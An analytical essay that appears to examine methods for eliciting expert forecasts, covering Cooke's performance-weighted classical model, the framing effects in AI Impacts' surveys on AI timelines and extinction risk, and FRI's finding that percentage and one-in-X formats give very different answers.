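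Software chooses the cut-off. For each possible value, it combines the remaining experts' forecasts and scores the combination on the seeds as if it were another expert. It then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. The cut-off also helps make the weights a proper scoring rule in the long run. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the target questions, as in a linear pool. A variant called item weights uses the information score for each question separately, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question gets less weight on that question.

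The classical model can give all the weight to one expert. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Item weights gave the best combined score in 24 studies, and in 12 of them the best expert received all the weight. In a study of volcanic hazards on Tristan da Cunha, one of the 18 experts received all the weight. Cooke argues that such a result doesn't reject the other experts, because a smaller group already captures what they would add. Even so, publishing that result as the view of 18 volcano experts would mislead readers.

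### Do the weights help on new questions?

Experts differ in how well they do. Of the 530 experts in the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed, about three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. But averaging their distributions with equal weights adds spread, which corrects much of their overconfidence. The equal-weight combination scored below 0.05 for calibration in only one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Performance weights therefore have to improve on an average that is already fairly well calibrated, mainly by narrowing it.

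On the seed questions used to set the weights, the performance-weighted combination had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than the equally weighted one in all but one of the 33 studies. The typical ratio was 3.4 to 1. This is weak evidence, since the software chose the cut-off to do well on those same questions.

Scoring the target questions would be a better test, but their answers are rarely known in time. Researchers instead calculate weights from some of the seeds and score both combinations on the rest. Robert Clemen began this in 2008 by leaving out one seed at a time, and Cooke responded the same year by splitting the seeds of larger studies in half. *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance of Cooke's classical model* (Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2014) used every possible split. Colson and Cooke, and later Cooke and colleagues, preferred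 splits that used 80% of the seeds to set the weights.

| Test | Studies | Comparisons won by performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one seed left out | 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke, seeds split in half | 13 | 20 of 26 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 62 | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of seeds set the weights | 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues, same design, including those 33 | 49 | 42 of 49 |

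Luck alone would produce nine or more wins out of 14 about 21% of the time, so Clemen's result was inconclusive. It would produce 26 or more out of 33 about 0.1% of the time, and 42 or more out of 49 about twice in ten million. Performance weights also won significantly more often than not when Colson and Cooke used 50%, 60%, 70% or 90% of the seeds, instead of 80%, to set the weights. With 20% to 40%, they won in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could be luck.

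Performance weights did better because they produced narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke found that they roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. On the seeds set aside in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Neither looks alarming, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But a study with ten seeds leaves only two for the test, and two questions can hardly reveal bad calibration. If one true value falls below the 5% quantile and the other falls in the next band up, the score is still 0.19. So there is strong evidence that performance weights produce narrower ranges, but much weaker evidence that those ranges are wide enough.

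How much weighting helps a study depends largely on how well calibrated its best expert is. Among the 49 studies, the typical ratio of combined scores on the held-back seeds was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The number of experts mattered less. In some studies, equal weights did better. In one of these, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, they did better on average no matter what share of the seeds was used to set the weights.

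Cooke and colleagues also checked single-number predictions, which the method doesn't explicitly reward. They compared three predictions for each seed: the plain average of the experts' medians, the median of the equal-weight combination, and the median of the combination with item weights. The plain average's errors were typically 1.46 times as large as the equal-weight median's and 1.65 times as large as the item-weight median's. The second ratio means item weights reduced error by 39%, not the 65% they report. Most of that reduction came from asking for whole distributions and combining those, since moving from equal weights to item weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. This comparison also used all the seeds, including the ones that set the weights.

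On the salmonella question, a few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that averaging single-number forecasts is risky in general, because experts' errors appear to include so many extreme misses that averaging more forecasts may not bring the result closer to the truth.

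In these studies, at least, most of the extra sharpness from averaging quantiles was unjustified. Colson and Cooke report that the quantile average had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33.

### Objections and replies

Colson and Cooke argue that Clemen's method of leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Their example is a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to the observed results, the weights are equal and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a chance of only 32%. A head that is left out also gets 32%. Over the ten tosses, these forecasts give the observed results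 about a hundredth of the probability that the 50% forecast gives them.

However, the example depends on an exactly even split of heads and tails. Across all the sequences a fair coin can produce, leaving out one toss gives the same average logarithmic score as predicting a new toss from nine earlier ones. The method therefore has no general bias when the score is an average over questions. The classical model's calibration score isn't such an average, so some bias could remain.

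Other analyses of this kind gave conflicting results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but later found no significant difference in 40. Colson and Cooke point out that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from the published results for the same studies, and that nobody had reported checking their code against the standard software. Colson and Cooke did check Eggstaff and colleagues' code, and corrected errors that affected a few cases.

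A more basic worry is that a short test may mostly measure luck. Cooke and colleagues checked this by randomly reassigning the experts' answers to each test question among the same number of imaginary experts, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the randomized panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the differences could be luck in about a fifth of the panels.

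This shows that experts have lasting habits, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weights, which doesn't follow. Even if experts truly differ, ten questions may measure the differences too roughly for the resulting weights to beat a plain average. Only the tests on held-back seed questions check whether the weights do beat it.

The weights can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none to all of the total. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights, although a client receives only one set.

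Researchers also disagree about what evidence would show whether weighting experts unequally is useful. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, complained that critics had evaluated the classical model without using the extensive public data on how experts perform. The critics, Bolger and Rowe (2015), maintained in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence would settle the question.

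Dividing the seeds at random is a fair test of whether skill on some seeds carries over to others, and the results since 2015 favour Cooke. But the analyst chose all the seeds because their answers are available soon, and the answers to the target questions are not. To test whether skill carries over to such questions, an experiment could ask experts both short-range and long-range questions, set the weights from the short-range ones and wait to score the others.

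### Seeds for questions about AI

The 33 studies that Cooke lists cover topics such as child health insurance, invasive carp, terrorism and airport safety. None is about AI, but the list ends in March 2015, so it doesn't show whether anyone has applied the method to AI since.

Seed questions about AI are easy to find if the target questions are close to things people already measure. An analyst could ask what a forthcoming model will score on an existing benchmark, what it will cost to run, or how many businesses will pay for it next quarter. These seeds would suit a target question about benchmark scores or adoption in two years.

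Seed questions about benchmark scores would be much less suitable for forecasts of catastrophe. Skill at predicting those scores may reflect close knowledge of how developers train models, whereas the chance of a disaster also depends on how governments, companies and criminals behave. Seeds must at least come from the expert's own field, because in the 1988 paper that introduced the method, people's scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own field.

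Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that would answer the target question but is impractical to run, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. For a question about how much AI helps criminals break into company networks, these could be unpublished trials in which people attempt such attacks with and without AI. For a question about human extinction, nothing similar can be measured.

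The classical model is also poorly suited to yes-or-no questions, because it scores quantiles. Experts can give quantiles for a date or a number of deaths, but not for "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" An analyst could still weight the experts' probabilities by their performance on the seed questions, but those weights would reflect skill at setting ranges, which may not carry over to judging the probability of a single unprecedented event.

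AI seeds may also be far from independent. One unexpectedly strong model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once, and an expert who failed to foresee it would miss all of them. Suppose expert B's 20 seeds carry only as much evidence as five independent ones. The statistic falls from 12.4 to 3.1 and the calibration score rises from 0.006 to about 0.37, so B's ranges would no longer look poorly calibrated. An analyst who treated the seeds as 20 separate tests would give B almost no weight because of a single surprise. Spreading the seeds over different subjects and dates would reduce this problem. The analyst would also have to check whether any experts work for the company whose results they are predicting, since they might already know the answers.

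The method also requires far more work than an ordinary survey. Analysts usually interview the experts or supervise them in a group. Cooke and colleagues advise against quantifying uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to a long list of experts and hoping that enough reply. A small AI panel could more easily handle the extra work of answering ten or twenty seeds. If performance weights did worse than equal weights on held-back seeds, the organisers could return to equal weights, as Colson and Cooke suggest.

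## Two ways of asking when AI will reach human level

The best-known expert forecasts of AI progress come from mass questionnaires, a method Cooke and colleagues advise against. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and asks when machines will outperform people and what the consequences will be.

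On several topics, AI Impacts words the question in more than one way and randomly assigns each expert one version. Its surveys are therefore also a large test of how a question's format affects experts' answers.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks about timing in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give quantile forecasts by saying how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability of reaching the milestone within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

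A person with coherent beliefs would reveal the same curve in both. Suppose a researcher believes the following about some milestone:

| Years from now | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has happened | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |

If the question fixes the probabilities, this researcher would answer 5, 20 and 50 years. If it fixes the years, the researcher would answer 25%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers lie on the same curve, which reaches 50% after 20 years.

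In practice, the two formats produced very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Its main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which roughly means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The fixed-probabilities group reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (about 2040), and the fixed-years group after 34 (about 2057). The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the effect is not limited to one sample.

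To combine answers from the two formats, Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This curve rises from zero today towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and speed. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, as in a linear pool, with equal weight on the two formats. The average reached 50% in 2047, which became the survey's headline date. The data give no reason to prefer equal weights to any others, and using only one format would have produced 2040 or 2057, depending on the format.

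The fitted curves also produce some dates that respondents never gave. If a person gives 10%, 20% and 30% for 10, 20 and 50 years, their 50% date has to come from extending the curve beyond 50 years. Fitting the curve this way also assumes that the milestone is certain to happen eventually. The fixed-probabilities format has a related problem, because someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone will never happen cannot truthfully name a year by which it is 90% likely.

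The experiments on interval formats suggest one reason to prefer fixed years. Naming a 10% date and a 90% date amounts to producing a range, while giving probabilities for fixed years is closer to judging one. But a range can be too narrow and still have the right centre, so this doesn't explain why the 50% date moved by 17 years. It may have moved because respondents took the list of 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint that 50 years was a reasonable time to wait.

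### Every task or every occupation

Changing what respondents were asked to forecast made a much bigger difference. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor" (FAOL). It defined HLMI as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL as the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

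| 2023 survey | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The experts' 50% date for FAOL is 69 years later than their 50% date for HLMI. But FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

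Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point to several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If the FAOL group expected wars or other disasters to halt research, their dates would be later. But this can hardly be the main reason. The HLMI forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it should be about 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is only 10%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-thirds chance that a disaster would prevent full automation by 2037.

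The questions that came first may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and health care. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has read the words "every task" without picturing a specific one. If so, the FAOL group thought harder about what the milestone requires, but their date isn't necessarily better, because they may have given too much weight to the one job they had in mind.

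Another result supports the idea that people answering the HLMI question did not go through the tasks. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked when AI could do each of 39 specific tasks. Respondents expected the last of these, solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, to take 27 years, three years longer than HLMI. We would expect all 39 to come well before HLMI, because the standard for them was easier to meet: a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could outdo human mathematicians without solving those particular problems.

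A third explanation is that people ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would actually stop hiring humans. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job, which would delay full automation indefinitely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes the same mistake when it says that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, contrary to the instruction respondents read. Language models drafted most of the report and humans checked it, so it is only weak evidence that AI researchers misread the question in the same way.

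AI Impacts could tell these explanations apart by varying one element at a time. It could ask some respondents about surgeons and truck drivers before the HLMI question, and ask others the FAOL question without those questions first. If the order of questions is responsible, most of the gap should be between respondents who answer the occupation questions first and those who don't, whether they are then asked about HLMI or FAOL.

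The choice of question determines whether the experts appear to expect human-level AI within the careers of today's students or in the next century. The headline date has always come from the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace (2022) announced that year's results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and noted that the forecast was biased because it left out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). Most newspaper readers who saw the date would not have known about this omission.

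### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts also varied how it asked about disaster. Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

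| Outcome in question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| They do so within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

The third row should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome. Misuse by a government or a terrorist group is another. Yet the narrower question produced the higher mean, and given the spread of the answers, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for the narrower question and 15.7% for the broader one. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

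The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

The lowest mean came from the question with five outcomes, and the question's format is a more likely reason than its content. People whose answers must add up to 100% have to set aside some probability for the good outcomes, whereas someone who gives a single probability for extinction can forget about them. The low mean is hard to explain by the content, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist.

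In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Grace argues that the finding is robust because all four medians were 5% or 10%. It is robust in that no version produced a median near zero. But the means differ by a factor of two, and the medians are insensitive because people prefer round numbers. If most answers are 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts a good deal, then double when a few more people choose 10%. All four questions also asked for percentages, and some people may give much smaller numbers when asked for one-in-X odds.

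It is also unclear what the respondents feared. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the questions also covered severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some of the researchers' written comments suggest that extinction accounts for a small part.

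### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical from one survey to the next, so it can compare forecasts across years even though the wording affects the forecasts in each survey.

| Fielded | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

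The numbers of respondents are from AI Impacts' page for the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for December 2024 are from a Hungarian press report on that survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059 and moved it by a year after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave full automation a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. Respondents seem to have chosen these round numbers to mean "a very long time" rather than calculated them.

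Almost all the movement in the forecasts came after 2022. The autumn 2023 survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and its HLMI date was 13 years earlier than the one from the survey a little over a year before. The two question formats can't explain this, because AI Impacts used both each time. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected a shorter wait (34 years) than the two formats combined had given in 2022 (37 years). The change from two publication venues to six in 2023 also doesn't seem to have had much effect.

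The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier over the same period, but the two changes were nearly the same as a share of the wait. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, so each became about a third shorter. Forecasts for nearer milestones moved far less. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average shift was one year, and forecasts for 11 of the tasks moved later. The events of 2023 seem to have changed researchers' general sense of the pace of AI more than their views about particular abilities.

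On the general extinction question, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for December 2024, up from 16.2% and 5% the year before. The median doubled while the mean rose by only two points, as we would expect given respondents' preference for round numbers. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

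AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. The dates from earlier surveys are useful mainly as history, and even 2042 reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024. The forecast had moved by 13 years between two surveys and by five years by the next, so it could easily have moved again before publication.

### Who answers, and how carefully

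Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In the latest survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

A reader named lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If every researcher who didn't reply would have put the chance below 5%, the true share would be about 9%. That scenario is implausibly extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the 85% who didn't reply.

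AI Impacts replies that it offered $50 and sent many reminders. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts adds that critics who thought most respondents had skipped the extinction questions misunderstood the design, which randomly gives each person only some of the questions.

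These figures are good evidence against the charge that people gave up in disgust halfway through, but they don't show what people who never opened the survey think. The most useful evidence about that group comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance given for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. Activists therefore did not produce the median, although they may have raised the mean, since people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers.

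The known imbalances in the sample skew the results in different directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they make up only around a tenth of the field. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so respondents in a fully representative sample might be more alarmed. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who see new models first, are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

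Another worry is that respondents put little effort into each answer. The whole survey takes about 15 minutes. In 2023, each respondent had to give three answers for each of four tasks, three more for HLMI or a series of answers about occupations, and then answer the questions about risk. That leaves about a minute for a question on which a forecasting team might spend days. With thousands of respondents, AI Impacts can measure the average first impression very precisely, but the two formats would still produce first impressions 17 years apart.

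AI Impacts largely accepts this point. Before the survey, it had people talk through their reasoning as they answered draft questions, which should have removed the worst misunderstandings. But Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues that even if the numbers are inaccurate, the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the stated guesses of many researchers than the unstated guess of an official. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither justifies planning around the 2042 date.

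### Finding out which format is better

Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether fixed years or fixed probabilities give more accurate forecasts, and nobody has since shown which does. For HLMI, nobody can find out until machines either reach it or fail to do so for decades.

The 39 shorter-range tasks allow a quicker test of the two formats, because AI Impacts randomly assigned the formats for these too. Each task drew about 250 forecasts. The combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Researchers could use the fitted curves from each format to find the probability that a task would be feasible by the end of each year, then compare the two formats' Brier scores.

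Anyone comparing the accuracy of the two formats would have to score every task, including those that AI still can't do. Scoring only the successes would almost automatically favor the format with the earlier dates. They would also need resolution criteria, which the survey lacks. Unless a leading laboratory has actually built a system, whether one could do so within a year is a matter of opinion. The 39 tasks are also not independent tests. If AI progress turned out faster than most researchers expected in 2023, the fixed-probabilities format would look better on nearly all of them at once, perhaps only because its dates were earlier.

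## Percentages against one-in-X odds for AI extinction

AI Impacts asked for percentages in every version of its extinction question, so its surveys can't show how much answers would change if people gave one-in-X odds instead. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found signs that the difference could be enormous when it surveyed the public as a comparison for its 2022 tournament on existential risks. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

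FRI first asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of several disasters as percentages. It then went back to the same sample and asked for answers in the form "a 1-in-X chance". This time it also gave respondents a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

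| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage, no examples | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, discussed the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He pointed out that the public's percentages had been close to the tournament's, which should make anyone relying on the tournament's figures cautious.

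The median for AI changed little relative to the median for all causes, going from 40% of it in the first survey to 50% in the second. Group medians can hide differences between individuals, but respondents may have had a fairly stable view of AI's share of the danger and almost none of its absolute size.

The smaller numbers are not necessarily more accurate. If the risk of extinction stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Mammal species typically last about a million years. Humans are unusually widespread and adaptable, but few respondents can have meant that we would last a thousand times as long.

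### Format, examples or both

FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the surveys can't show which change lowered the answers. Respondents were also answering for the second time, which can change answers by itself.

Readers argued about the cause in the discussion of FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which introduced the tournament report. One reader expected the drop to persist even with minimal examples, because people mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see one-in-X odds in connection with lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might write 0.1%, which feels low, but reject the equivalent "one in a thousand" because it feels high.

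Karger gives an example of a percentage that seems to express an attitude more than a calculation. As he recalls, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then put the chance at about 15%.

Asking the question may also inflate the answers. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which sets out FRI's research plans, Morris (2023) notes that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked to think about them.

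Another reader suspected that the examples affected the answers more than the format did. The examples are an odd informational treatment, because the frequency of deaths by lightning is no evidence about AI and shouldn't change anyone's belief about it. They could still improve the answers by helping people understand very small numbers. Karger thinks many people can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000, and someone who typed 2% to mean "tiny" would be right to change the number after seeing the list. But the list could also anchor people's answers to the odds it shows.

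FRI surveyed the public again with a list that left out the rarest events, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. If the examples had only taught people the scale, their answers shouldn't have depended on where the list stopped. Karger thinks these respondents may be badly calibrated or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, the researchers' choice of list largely determined those respondents' figures. Karger did not say what share of the sample did this, so it's unclear how much of the original drop it explains.

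Reference events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more common and said 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of 1.4. This was one person answering one question, and lightning helped because she could reason about which death was more common, which is much harder to do when comparing lightning with AI extinction.

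### Separating the two effects

A better experiment would randomly assign new respondents to six groups, crossing the two formats with three sets of examples:

| Format | No examples | Common events only | Rare events included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | FRI's first survey | not tested | not tested |
| 1 in X | not tested | not tested | FRI's follow-up |

The common events could include rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). In the percentage groups, lightning would appear as 0.0003%. One reader proposed running only two of the missing groups, one with percentages and rare events and one with odds and common events. This would show which influence was stronger, but all six groups are needed to measure both influences and see whether they reinforce each other.

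Researchers would need to compare the medians as ratios, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). FRI's median for extinction from any cause fell by 5.9 orders of magnitude. Suppose that switching to odds without examples lowered the median from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 (1.7 orders of magnitude), and that adding examples of rare events to the percentage question lowered it from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000 (2.7). The two effects would add up to 4.4, and the remaining 1.5 would come from using odds and examples together. This interaction is plausible because a person who has just read about lightning can easily write "1 in 15 million", but few people would type 0.0000067%.

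The examples should also cover similar periods. FRI's list mixed a single coin flip with risks over a lifetime, while its questions were about events before 2100. A lifetime chance of 1 in 50,000 is about 1 in 4 million per year, so a respondent who understands probability but misreads the period can still be wrong by a factor of 80.

### Would experts shift as much?

At the time of Karger's September 2024 interview, FRI had not yet tried the reference events on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the public's shift had surprised the team, which had thought a lot about framing effects but not much about this one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had listed the choice of elicitation tools among the challenges of such work.

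The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views, which the format would influence less, and because superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the public. The reader who had raised the problem agreed that the effect would be smaller, but replied that the difference would still be massive even if superforecasters' estimates fell by only three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, instead of six.

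If the tournament's medians for AI extinction by 2100 fell by the same factors, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the AI experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The eightfold disagreement between the groups would disappear, and both figures would be too small to attract much attention from governments.

The tournament's data partly support the employee. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format didn't prevent tiny answers. For 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. However, FRI had given participants earlier expert estimates where these existed, and those could have anchored their answers too.

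A good record in ordinary forecasting tournaments is only weak evidence that someone can estimate the risk of AI extinction well. Replying to criticism from Taleb and colleagues, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that superforecasting research aimed to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, not to assess extreme risks. This required questions that resolved quickly, and someone can earn an excellent record on such questions without ever having to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

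### Lists of answers

A list of possible answers can influence people much as a list of examples can. In two 2021 surveys, people working on long-term AI risk estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which can mean extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In one survey, 44 respondents could enter any probability, and the median was 30%. In the other, 75 respondents chose from a list of options, and the median was 10%. The second survey also counted catastrophes caused by misuse of AI, so its median should have been higher.

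The organiser of the first survey criticised the list because it could lead respondents to think small answers were normal. Fourteen of its 33 options were below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two were above 90%. The middle option was 20%, whereas it would have been 50% on an evenly spaced list from 0% to 100%.

The people who answered also differed. Among respondents who named their employer, 19% in the first survey and 2% in the second worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's staff gave a median of 70% in the first survey, but excluding them and everyone who named no employer lowers that survey's median only to 26%. The surveys also invited people from different organisations and worded their questions differently, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the list affected the answers. Randomly giving half of a sample a list with more high options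 would show its effect.

A reader of Morris's post suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then for a more exact figure. With this method, respondents don't need to know anything about lightning. But the researcher still has to decide where the list ends, and the FRI respondents who chose the lowest number available would presumably do so again.

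Another reader proposed splitting the extinction question into parts. FRI counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, which requires the deaths of 99.99994% of people, and the reader guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%. Researchers could first ask for the chance of a smaller catastrophe and then for the chance that it gets worse, one stage at a time. Forecasters might then not have to estimate very small probabilities. But the number of stages could be another source of bias. If people tend to say about 10% at every stage, three stages give 1 in 1,000 and six give 1 in 1,000,000.

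### Why scores can't settle it

Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says 0.1%, which is a thousand times too high. Compared with the correct answer, this raises the expected Brier score by

(0.001 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.000001

If the organisers deducted $1,000 for each point of Brier score, a forecaster who meant one in a million but answered one in a thousand would lose an extra tenth of a cent. The Brier score is still proper, but it gives people almost no reason to work out which of the two they mean. The logarithmic score penalises the same mistake by about 0.001, which is a thousand times as much but still very little.

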